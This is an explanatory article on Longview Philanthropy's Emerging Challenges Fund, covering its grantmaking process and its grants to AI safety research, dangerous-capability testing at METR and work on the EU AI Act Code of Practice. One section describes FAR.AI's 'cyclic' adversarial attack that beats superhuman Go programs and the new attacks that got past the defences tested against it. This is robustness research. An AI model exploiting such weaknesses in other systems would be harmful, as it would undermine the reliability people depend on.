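# AI governance and safety grants by Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

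## How the fund worked and how it chose grants

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) was a charitable fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone could give to it. Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises major donors, chose the grants. Giving What We Can (GWWC), a charity that encourages effective giving and runs a donation platform, collected the donations. The fund opened in August 2022 and stopped accepting new donations in 2026. By then, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, according to the closing notice on Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page.

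All of that money came from a single pool. Part of it went to AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Part went to technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. The rest paid for work on biological and nuclear risks.

### From launch to closure

Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page, and it mainly helps wealthy people give away large sums. GWWC came up with the idea of a fund open to everybody. In *Evaluation report*, a review of the fund that GWWC published that November, Townsend (2023) recalled that GWWC had wanted an option for people who preferred to support larger projects that are easy to understand. GWWC asked Longview to pick the grants, partly because of Longview's reputation.

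The two organisations announced the fund on 11 August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, named after the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority today. Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, expected longtermism to become much more mainstream, with Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* about to come out, and they wanted to give newcomers a simple way to act on it. At best, they thought the fund could follow a similar path to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it stayed far smaller. The first grant report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), put the total at 295 donors and just over $175,000. Eight months later, the second report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), gave running totals of 598 donors and more than $750,000.

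In November 2023 the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview became its sole owner. GWWC had begun to evaluate the grantmakers it recommended and was poorly placed to judge a fund whose publicity it wrote, so it gave up the fund's communications. Townsend told donors that this made no material difference to the grantmaking. The fund's original scope had included promoting longtermist ideas as well as reducing risks, but when Longview introduced its 2024 report, it described only the aim of reducing risks.

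Longview gave time as its reason for closing the fund in 2026. Running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview sees its "comparative advantage" in advising major donors. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reported $1.5 million in contributions to the fund for 2025 and more than $50 million directed by Longview in all that year. The fund's intake equalled about 3% of that total, yet the fund had its own public reports and selection rules, which fits Longview's explanation. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations it received by 30 September 2026 go into one last grant round, due in late 2026.

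The founders planned to make grants about once a quarter, but reports never came that often. By the first report, GWWC was aiming to publish one every six months. The second came two months late with an apology, and from 2024 Longview reported once a year. The December 2023 report came just after the handover, so it was Longview's first. Granted AI's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a copy of the fund's page, lists it among the older reports.

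| Report | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GWWC, with comments from Longview | The first four grants |
| August 2023 | GWWC, with comments from Longview | Five grants |
| December 2023 | Longview | Further grants from 2023 |
| 2024 Report | Longview | The 2024 grants, and updates on those of 2023 |
| 2025 Annual Report | Longview | Six grants |
| Final report | Longview | Promised for late 2026; had not appeared by 6 December 2026 |

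### How Longview picked a grant

The fund did not take applications, at least at first. Townsend told a reader of the launch announcement that this was something to review within the first year. In the first report, Giving What We Can said that Longview's staff spent thousands of hours a year finding and evaluating opportunities, none of it specifically for the fund, and then chose those that fitted the fund's scope.

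Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* page gives the fullest account of that general work. Staff begin with problem areas, favouring those where a solution would matter a great deal, progress could come quickly and few others are working. They draw up a longlist of projects from their own research and a network of outside experts, then investigate the most promising in two stages. In the first, they identify the questions they need to answer: what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, what would happen without the money, how good the key people are, why the project might fail and whether it could do harm. In the second, they try to answer those questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions.

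Longview recommends a grant only if at least two members of the team regard it as exceptional. The written recommendation explains how the grant is expected to have an impact and gives the strongest case against it, along with the reasons for recommending it anyway. After a donor or one of Longview's funds has paid, staff check in regularly with the grantee and consider whether they would make the same grant again.

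Townsend found that the internal documents GWWC's reviewers saw usually made a grant's theory of change (the steps by which the money should reduce risk) easy to follow. The documents also included outside advisers' discussion of the case for and against particular grants. Finally, Longview ranked the candidates roughly and informally and funded from the top, while also considering whether to save the money for later or pass an opportunity to another funder.

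Townsend described how Longview investigated one ECF grant, without naming the recipient. Another funder had referred the grant to Longview. Staff consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend thought were about as well qualified as anyone could be for that grant, and spoke to the previous funder, who knew the technical side. They also checked references on the people involved and made part of the funding conditional on the first year's results. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones, but had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most key premises because the subject was technical and outside GWWC's experience.

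That reliance on advisers mattered especially for AI. When the fund launched, Nuño Sempere commented that none of its managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants can be hard to evaluate. Townsend replied that in those areas Longview would rely heavily on others with the expertise, including the work of Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. Longview has since hired, and expected to start 2026 with six AI grantmakers. The earliest AI grants therefore probably relied more on outside expertise than later ones did.

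According to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, the size of each grant depended on how much money the fund held and how much the recipient needed. Longview deliberately spread the first round across causes because, Giving What We Can explained, even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk the next dollar would do most to reduce. It added that this might change if one cause proved persistently more cost-effective. Giving What We Can also warned donors that many grants would be fungible. Another funder would otherwise have made them, so their effect was to free up that funder's money.

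### The two extra tests

Beyond its usual standard, Longview looked for projects that suited a public fund. It wanted them to be "legible", its word for having a public case for impact that a wide range of donors could understand, and likely to benefit from having many donors instead of one.

In 2022, a grant had to meet only one of the two criteria. Townsend and colleagues joined them with "and/or", and their example for the second was a group promoting longtermist ideas to the public, which might be more effective with democratic funding. GWWC kept the "and/or" in both of its grant reports.

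By 2024 the fund was using the two tests together. Longview Philanthropy wrote that it would "prefer to support" projects that passed both. A preference allows exceptions, but the explanation of the first test said that grantees "must have" a compelling and transparent case. On the second test, Longview said only that support from a large number of donors was often of particular value. It presented that year's grants to European civil society groups as the model of a good fit.

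The 2025 text separated the tests again. For legibility, Longview Philanthropy now required the case for a project to be public as well as compelling and transparent. It rewrote the second test around independence, because some organisations can point to the fund's roughly 2,000 individual donors to show that they do not answer to a major funder or to industry. Longview wrote that grantees "often, though not always, pass this test", so benefiting from the broad donor base counted in a project's favour but, unlike legibility, was not required. The version of the text that Granted AI copied refers specifically to policy organisations when describing this benefit, which makes sense because a group that advises lawmakers on AI has more to lose if people suspect that someone has bought its views.

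On the day of the launch, Sempere suspected that the fund's requirement that grants be legible, or easy to explain, might exclude the best opportunities. Another commenter, Linch, replied that this was less of a problem than it seemed, because a skilled grantmaker who found a great but obscure project could refer it to another funder. Townsend agreed, but shared some of Sempere's intuition and thought a few of the smaller, stranger grants made elsewhere might well do more good per dollar. A year later, after studying both kinds of fund, Townsend no longer held that view. The evaluation still counted legibility as a constraint and called the fund a poor fit for donors who expect hard-to-explain projects to be the most cost-effective.

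### What GWWC's evaluation found

GWWC's November 2023 evaluation is the main outside evidence on whether the process worked as Longview described it, but GWWC was not fully independent of the fund. It had initiated the fund and written the fund's reports, and both GWWC and Longview were projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures. The evaluation's main author, Townsend, had also signed the launch announcement. He declared the institutional conflicts near the top of the evaluation, along with other limits. GWWC had spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed that year, a good part of that on planning and internal discussion, and its researchers had no deep expertise in catastrophic risk. They saw nearly the whole case for several ECF grants, but for the others they saw only what Longview had sent to donors, which generally contained fewer considerations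 than staff had weighed internally.

Within those limits, Townsend judged the process solid and the resulting grants plausibly very cost-effective. GWWC decided to recommend the fund and to give it half the budget of GWWC's own Risks and Resilience Fund. The reviewers had less evidence about how Longview rejected grants than about how it approved them, because they saw only one case that staff had considered thoroughly and then not funded.

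One criticism was that some investigations went much deeper than others. Forecasts were also optional in the template, and Longview told GWWC that it checked them only when a grant came up for renewal. In at least one case there was very little discussion of how large the grant should be. Townsend did not hold all of this against Longview, because larger grants seemed to get more reasoning and some of the variation may have come from how much Longview chose to share. The current *Grantmaking* page presents quantitative predictions as a standard part of every recommendation, so either Longview has become more consistent about them since 2023 or the page describes an ideal.

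Unlike several other grantmakers that GWWC reviewed, Longview had no single measure of benefit and no threshold that a grant had to clear. It argued that defining such a measure, and updating it as its reserves and the expected supply of projects changed, would require a lot of work that staff could put into finding and assessing grants. With so few grants to compare, it said, staff could remember the candidates and rank them directly. Townsend found this persuasive, and it is a reasonable argument for a fund that made four grants in its first round and five in its second. Longview said it would reconsider if the volume grew. Across all its funds and advice, it supported more than 50 projects in 2025.

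In late 2025, Giving What We Can listed another evaluation of the fund among its next priorities, but the fund closed before that happened.

In almost every case where GWWC could see Longview's internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible downsides or the case against the grant, but the public grant reports included none of this. Townsend attributed the omission largely to GWWC, which had written the reports, and urged Longview to be more even-handed once it took them over.

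In the first two reports, Longview comments on each of the nine grants, usually with one sentence on the grounds for the grant and one on what the money will pay for. In its comment on a $110,000 grant to two Harvard researchers, for example, Longview cites "excellent reviews of their prior work" and then mentions a compute cluster and graduate students. None of the nine comments includes a reason against the grant, though Longview may have had objections it did not publish. Readers cannot tell from the comments how close a decision was, what worried the staff or which projects lost out. When Longview Philanthropy described the entries in its own 2024 report, it listed a summary of each project, its theory of change and the host organisation's track record, but not downsides.

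## Grants for AI safety research and for testing AI systems

Between December 2022 and December 2023, the fund made four grants totaling $500,000 to groups that study or test AI systems. The amounts for the first three come from Giving What We Can's list of grants. The amount for the fourth, to FAR.AI, comes from Longview Philanthropy's announcement of its 2024 report. The announcement also briefly describes the results of each 2023 grant.

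| Recipient | Grant report | Amount | Result, in Longview's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | December 2022 | $70,000 | None given |
| ARC Evals, now METR | August 2023 | $220,000 | "Automated AI evaluations" |
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | August 2023 | $110,000 | "Investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails" |
| FAR.AI | December 2023 | $100,000 | "Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI" |

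### Training researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, received the largest grant of the first round. CHAI studies value learning, among other subjects. The goals programmers write down tend to leave out things people care about, and a capable system may pursue those goals too literally. Value learning researchers therefore try to build systems that infer what people want, for example from their choices.

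According to Giving What We Can, Longview's reasons for the grant were CHAI's "strong track record of training and enabling current and future alignment researchers" and its role in building up the academic field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The $70,000 would go to graduate students, affiliated researchers and the infrastructure they needed.

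A grant like this is hard to judge afterwards because doctoral students take years to finish and some would have found other funding. Longview's 2024 updates covered only the grants it counted as 2023 grants, so they left out CHAI, even though its money was due in January 2023.

### Looking inside AI systems at Harvard

Wattenberg and Viégas work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI system. Engineers build a modern language model by training a neural network, a very large set of numbers that the training process adjusts until the network gives good answers. Nobody writes the model's rules or decides what each number should mean, so its developers may not know how it arrived at an answer.

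Researchers feed text into the network and record the values that appear inside it. They then look for a pattern in those values that goes with a particular concept, such as a city or a person's age. A match could be a coincidence, so they change the pattern and run the network again. If the answer changes as they expected, the pattern probably helps to produce it.

Interpretability matters for safety because ordinary testing covers only the situations the testers thought of. If researchers knew why a model behaved well in a test, they could better predict whether it would behave well elsewhere. Giving What We Can called a better understanding of AI systems one of the "more straightforward" ways to ensure that they are safe. The research is still difficult, because finding where a network stores one concept leaves most of the network unexplained.

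The Harvard lab was new at the time. According to an older description of the grant, preserved in Granted AI's copy of the fund's page, the lab's researchers would continue trying to locate specific concepts and facts within a neural network. This work requires machines on which they can see and change a model's internal values as it runs, which is presumably why much of the $110,000 was for a compute cluster, a group of linked computers. The rest was mainly for graduate students, and possibly postdoctoral researchers.

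Longview cited good reviews, and Giving What We Can wrote that the two professors' plans were likely to advance the field. Giving What We Can did not say which plans looked most promising or what the lab might discover.

The result Longview reported in 2024 fits the grant's purpose. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model's "beliefs" are roughly the information it holds internally about something, such as a guess about its user, and its guardrails are the limits its developers have trained it to follow. However, Longview says only that the lab "investigated" the subject, not what it found or whether the findings made any system safer.

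### FAR.AI and the Go programs

FAR.AI is a non-profit AI safety research institute that began work in July 2022. Its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), reported 12 full-time staff and 13 academic papers. FAR.AI also supported other people's safety work through a coworking space with 40 members and events that had reached more than 160 machine-learning experts.

The grant to FAR.AI came late in 2023. It is not on Giving What We Can's list, which runs to August of that year, and the *Longview Philanthropy* page on Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, places it in the December report. Longview's 2024 announcement doesn't give a reason for the grant or break down how FAR.AI would spend it.

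The "superhuman AI" in Longview's summary plays Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs are far stronger than any human, but FAR.AI showed that amateurs could beat them by playing what it called a "cyclic" pattern. The amateur gets the program to build a ring of stones and then gradually surrounds the ring. The program does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

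A system can therefore perform very well on average and still fail badly against someone who knows its weak spot. Researchers use the term "robustness" for resistance to this kind of failure. Robustness matters more for an AI system that guards a computer network than for one that plays a game, because an attacker can keep looking for a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly.

FAR.AI next tried to repair the programs. *Beyond the Board* describes tests of three defences. They worked against known attacks, but the team then found new kinds of attack that got past them. This result is stronger than the original defeat because it suggests that the weakness was more than a single gap in the programs' training. Still, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and language models work differently. The Go research is a reason to look for similar failures in other systems, but it cannot show how common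 they are.

It is unclear how much of this the ECF paid for. FAR.AI listed the Go vulnerabilities among its achievements in *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), published on 20 November, before the grant report. The work on defences followed in 2024. Longview's summary could describe either piece of research, and only the later one clearly came after the grant.

FAR.AI has grown a great deal since then. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it announced plans to expand its research and to hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. It also leads a group of organisations that won a European Commission contract to monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. Another member, SecureBio, received $60,000 from the ECF's first round for its work on biological risks. SecureBio's part of the contract runs for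 three years and includes building tests of AI models' knowledge of biology and measuring how human experts do on them.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities: ARC Evals, now METR

The largest of the four grants went to ARC Evals, then the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center. It is now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm.

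This kind of test is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. The testers choose an ability that would worry them, such as breaking into computer networks without help. They write tasks that require it, give the model the software tools it would need, and record how often it succeeds. They also have to make a serious effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails because the instructions were poor or a tool was missing may succeed once someone else fixes the problem, so a failure is less conclusive than a success.

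Giving What We Can described a two-step approach to AI governance that ARC Evals was helping to develop:

1. Before a new large-scale system is released, find out whether it is capable of potentially catastrophic activities.
2. If it is, require strong guarantees that it will not carry them out.

ARC Evals worked mainly on the first step. The advantage of the approach is that it places the heaviest demands on the systems that could do the most damage. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack, its developer does not need to prove that it would refuse to. But a test alone does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The second step also needs someone with the authority to hold back a release and some agreement on what a strong guarantee would be. Giving What We Can's summary did not specify who would have that authority or what guarantee would be strong enough.

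AI companies and policy researchers have since used a similar idea under the name "if-then commitments", which *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains. A company decides in advance which protections it must have by the time its models reach each dangerous capability. If the protections are not ready, it stops making its models more capable until they are. This goes further than the approach in the 2023 grant report, which applied before release, because even an unreleased model can put a company at risk, for example if someone steals it.

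Longview said it made the $220,000 grant because ARC Evals had a "strong plan for contributing to AI governance" and had made "promising early progress". The organisation was new, but it had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude for certain dangerous capabilities before their release. Such access is valuable because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, though it also leaves the tester dependent on the developer's cooperation.

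Most of the money was for staff, though some might go to computing, depending on what else ARC Evals raised. Giving What We Can estimated that ARC Evals could use millions of dollars over the following 18 months, so the ECF was covering only a small part of the need.

By 2024 Longview was reporting that METR had automated AI evaluations. When software can set the tasks and score the answers, a tester can run far more of them and repeat the same test on each new model, which helps when companies release models every few months. Longview does not say in its summary how much of the process METR automated or whether the automatic scores were as reliable as human ones.

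METR also found much larger supporters. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced backing from a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

### Where METR stands in 2026

METR is now best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein explained the problem with the usual way of measuring progress, which is to count how many tasks a model gets right in a fixed set called a benchmark. Models do badly at first and then improve until they solve nearly everything. The benchmark is then saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to distinguish a good model from a better one.

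In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR team led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West timed skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes about half the time. This measure puts old and new models on one scale, in units that people outside the field can understand, but METR has to keep adding longer tasks as models improve.

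The AI Futures Project, a group that predicts the course of AI development, uses these figures to estimate when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In 2026 the group switched to METR's updated measure, Time Horizon 1.1, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two of its forecasters, who had thought the time horizon was doubling about every five and a half months, revised their estimates to four months and four and a half months. Doubling every four months would make the horizon eight times as long after a year, compared with about four and a half times as long at the old rate.

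However, a time horizon measures general ability, not danger. A model that can complete a day's programming may not be able to help someone build a weapon, so the two-step approach still needs separate tests for particular threats. Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that the science behind such tests was underdeveloped. Researchers did not know how many capabilities would change as models grew, or how much more a finished model could do with further training or better tools. This is a serious problem for a test run only once, before release, because the model may become more capable afterwards.

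METR's influence in 2026 is good evidence that Longview picked a capable organisation early, but much weaker evidence that METR's success depended on the ECF's money, since METR needed a lot of funding in 2023 and other donors also contributed.

### The research grants of 2025

The ECF's AI grants in 2024 paid for policy work, and none went to technical AI safety research. Longview's preference for groups that benefit from having many donors may explain this, since having many donors matters less to a university lab than to a policy group. An organisation that tests companies' models is more like a policy group in this respect, because people need to trust that its results do not depend on the companies.

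Research came back in 2025, when the fund made six grants across policy and research. Longview Philanthropy announced its annual report on them on 19 November of that year. The announcement does not name the recipients or give the size of each grant, but Longview Philanthropy described three subjects on the research side:

- what AI systems are capable of
- whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology
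- how rapid AI progress might affect society more broadly.

The fund's page described the second subject more loosely, as possible misuse by "malicious actors", without mentioning biology. Both descriptions suggest that the fund had moved towards measuring AI and its effects. Three of the four earlier grants had gone to groups that mainly trained researchers or studied how AI systems work and fail. The fourth had gone to METR, whose main job was to find out what the systems could do.

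### Why Longview chose these groups

In its public comments on CHAI, Harvard and ARC Evals, Longview mostly pointed to what the grantees had already done. It cited the researchers CHAI had trained and the reviews of the Harvard grantees' earlier work. Although ARC Evals was the newest of the three, Longview credited it for early progress as well as for its plan.

There is a good case for choosing grants this way. As Townsend noted in Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation, experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant is even beneficial, and there are no widely agreed measures of success. A funder that cannot measure how much its grants reduce risk can at least judge whether the researchers are good. But good researchers can still choose an unproductive question, and a reference is little help in judging whether they need the money. Relying on past success also favours people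 who are already well known. In reviewing an older Longview grant outside the fund, Townsend agreed that the people had good track records but thought the internal notes on those records were somewhat one-sided, since they contained no negative points.

The public comments on the three grants also contain no forecasts. Longview did not say how many students CHAI should train, what the Harvard lab should be able to explain after a year or how many models ARC Evals should test. Even rough forecasts can be useful. Longview had written down forecasts for the older grant, and Townsend compared them with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected. Without forecasts, donors to the ECF could not check the three grants in the same way.

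## Grants for AI policy and government expertise

The largest item in the fund's published tables is a set of six policy grants, totalling $733,000, made in 2024 to European civil society organisations. According to Longview Philanthropy, these organisations had been "invited to help draft the EU AI Act's Code of Practice". The grants made up more than half of the fund's allocations that year, and their total was nearly 50% more than that of the four safety and testing grants of 2022 and 2023. Longview's public summary does not list the six organisations or the amount each received.

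### The Code of Practice and who wrote it

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. All providers of these models have duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely because a model is very capable or very widely used. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice sets out specific steps companies can take to meet them.

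The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. According to the Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the office issued an open call for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first meeting, with nearly 1,000 participants, on 30 September. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the nine chairs and vice-chairs of three of those groups, led the work on the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, republished on its website about the Act, the nine said they had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking.

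The chairs wrote the text, and civil society groups commented on it. In each of three rounds, a participant could speak at a working group meeting or send written comments within two weeks. A small organisation could be useful if it had someone who could read a technical draft quickly, notice a loophole and suggest better wording. Large AI companies have lawyers and policy staff for this, but a small charity may have to hire someone or take people off other work. The grants presumably paid for that, though Longview's summary describes their purpose only as "Emergency Support".

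The phrase "invited to help draft" therefore overstates the role most participants had. A group with an employee serving as a chair or vice-chair would have had much more influence, but Longview does not say whether any of the six groups had an employee in either position.

Because the Code was mainly for companies that make general-purpose models, the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critique by the Brussels lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that this gave technology companies far more access and sidelined civil society. Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

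The two complaints are compatible, since one is about time with the chairs and the other is about numbers. Companies could make their case in smaller meetings with nobody from civil society there to answer them, though the chairs did need to learn from the companies which measures were workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the chairs were planning further invitations to civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

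### Longview's reasons for the six grants

Longview called the work "vitally important" and easy for donors to understand. The Code turned out to matter because most leading Western AI companies signed it. It is less certain how much any one of the nearly 1,000 participants could change it.

A new law needs detailed rules, and companies will try to shape them, so the general case for involving independent experts is clear. But one civil society group may care mostly about copyright or discrimination and another about biological weapons. A donor who reads only the public summary cannot tell which concerns the $733,000 supported.

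Longview's second argument was that these groups needed varied sources of money to remain "credibly independent from any single interest group". This is a good argument in a process where the other main participants were the companies facing regulation. It applies even if the grants were fungible, as Giving What We Can warned many would be. Suppose a think tank gets its entire $1 million budget from one foundation. If the ECF gives it $120,000 and the foundation cuts its grant by the same amount, the think tank has no more money than before, but it depends on the foundation for 88% of its budget instead of all of it.

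Still, an ECF grant diversifies a recipient's funding less than the number of donors suggests. About 2,000 people paid into the fund, but Longview alone decided who received the money and whether to renew a grant. A recipient that lost Longview's confidence would lose all of those donors at once. Longview's summary doesn't list the groups' other funders, so readers can't work out how much more independent the grants made them.

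Another reason was the need for speed. Drafting began two months after the call for participants, and the Commission wanted the Code finished by May 2025. A foundation that takes half a year to decide on an application would have missed most of the work. The ECF already held its donors' money, and Longview Philanthropy has said that its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities "within days". Speed is probably the strongest of the three reasons, although Longview's summary includes no payment dates to show whether the money arrived in time for the early rounds.

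Quick grants do not solve these organisations' longer-term funding problem. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a review by the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society work on AI, found that the fund's grantees' main priority was core funding over several years, which covers general costs and is not tied to one project. Without it, some groups had to offer staff short, insecure contracts. Many also struggled to get introductions to funders that accept only invited proposals. The ECF did not take applications when it launched, so a European group that Longview did not already know would have had the same trouble with it.

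Longview Philanthropy also presented the six grants as filling a gap that other funders had missed or could not easily fill. Other philanthropists had not overlooked European AI rules in general. The European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations* describes a €4 million programme, Making Regulation Work, to help ensure that new and existing rules hold companies to account in practice. But that programme covers much more than the Code and the extreme risks the ECF cared about. There may well have been few other funders who could pay for work on the Code's severe risks at a few weeks' notice.

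### How the Code ended

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

The Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, gives two examples of systemic risk that are close to the ECF's concerns: models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. Under the chapter, a company decides in advance how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It then tests the model against those criteria, adds safeguards where needed and protects the model from theft. It reports its findings to the AI Office and must also report serious incidents. The reasoning is similar to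 that of the two-step approach ARC Evals was helping to develop in 2023, in which a dangerous capability triggers a demand for stronger guarantees, and Europe now has a regulator to receive the results.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page currently lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

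Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must prove their compliance by other means.

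The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

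The Commission has started to use these powers, though with few people. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

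### What the six groups contributed

Longview's summary does not link any part of the Code to any of the six groups, and the Commission said the drafts reflected the views of about 1,000 stakeholders. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying the process, formally requested documents from the AI Office to find out which civil society organisations took part and how they contributed. His request suggests that this was not clear from the public record.

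The AI Act already required companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Code would have covered them whether or not the ECF paid anyone to attend. The existence of a chapter on severe risks is therefore not evidence that the grants worked. The groups could have influenced details that can determine whether a rule has any effect, such as how thorough the tests must be, whether outsiders check them and how soon a company must report an incident.

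Someone who knew the names could look for that kind of influence by comparing a group's written comments with the next draft. If a loophole disappeared soon after a group pointed it out, the group could reasonably claim some of the credit, though other participants might have asked for the same change.

### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Horizon received $150,000 in 2024 for "placing technical expertise in government". It is an American non-profit that recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, trains them in how policymaking works, and places them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

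Congressional staff often cover many subjects, and few have worked in AI. When they need to know whether a proposed rule is technically possible, the easiest people to ask may be lobbyists for the companies it would affect. A fellow in the office can answer such questions without representing a company. Some fellows stay in government afterwards, so a programme like this can have effects long after the grant is spent.

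Longview does not say in its public summary why it chose Horizon in particular, and refers readers to the full 2024 report. Its general case for AI grants in the summary is that philanthropy can reduce the risks by "improving governments' capacity", among other things, and Horizon fits that description closely.

It also fits the fund's preference for groups that benefit from having many donors. People reasonably ask who is paying when a private organisation puts advisers into a legislature, and funding from about 2,000 members of the public is easier to defend than funding from one wealthy person. But Longview made the decision for all of these donors, as it did with the European grants.

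It is much harder to measure how Horizon's fellows affect policy than to count how many it places, because a staff member's work usually appears under a politician's name. A fellow might persuade an office to rewrite a bill and leave no public trace.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, received $150,000 for "advising on biosecurity & AI policy". Its staff research what a government should do, write recommendations and discuss them with officials. Longview does not report how much of the grant went to AI.

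Horizon places people in host offices, which decide what they work on, whereas the Centre argues for particular policies. A donor to the Centre therefore relies more on its judgement about which policies would reduce risk. But the Centre's influence should be easier to trace, because anyone can compare its published recommendations with what the government later did, although officials may already have been planning the same thing.

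The 2024 table gives the purpose of each grant but not its results, because Longview listed both organisations among its new grants. Longview's November 2025 announcement covers that year's grants and gives no update on either organisation. Longview marked one other 2024 grant as jointly funded with its partners, but neither of these, so the ECF probably provided the full $150,000 in each case.

### The policy grants of 2025

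Longview continued to support policy work in 2025. It did not give names or amounts for that year's policy grants in its announcement, but said they were meant to shape the governance of frontier AI (the most capable models) in the United States and Europe. Methods included building "talent pipelines" into government and arranging discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control.

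Building a talent pipeline is the kind of work Horizon does, and the European part may have continued the work on the AI Act. The Code was finished by the time of the announcement, and the next problem was getting companies to follow it. These descriptions don't show whether Longview renewed any of the 2024 grants or chose new recipients.

The discussions with China also had a precedent. In 2024 the fund gave $50,000 to Pacific Forum, a foreign policy research institute, for "Track II" dialogues between the two countries. In these dialogues, academics, former officials and other people outside government discuss problems that their governments find difficult to discuss directly. Participants can explore ideas without committing their countries to them, then take promising ones back to officials at home.

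This could be useful for AI because each government may fear that being cautious would let the other get ahead. Unofficial talks can help the two sides learn which dangers they both take seriously and what sort of agreement each could verify. But the participants cannot bind anyone, and even a very good meeting achieves little if officials ignore it. Longview's phrase "AI and arms control" could mean that the talks were about limits on AI itself, its effect on nuclear weapons, or both.

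The ECF paid for only some of Longview's policy work. In 2025, Longview also supported US policy advocacy, which it considered underfunded. It offered donors of more than $100,000 access to a private Frontier AI Fund. Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, so it can use those funds for confidential or riskier projects. The public fund was better suited to policy work that Longview could explain openly.

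## How AI's share of the giving changed

By the end of 2024, the fund had announced $2.2 million in grants. Projects wholly about AI received $1,233,000 of that, or 56%. Their share was 40% in the first round and just under 60% in 2023 and 2024. Under a looser definition of an AI grant, the share kept rising and reached 80% in 2024.

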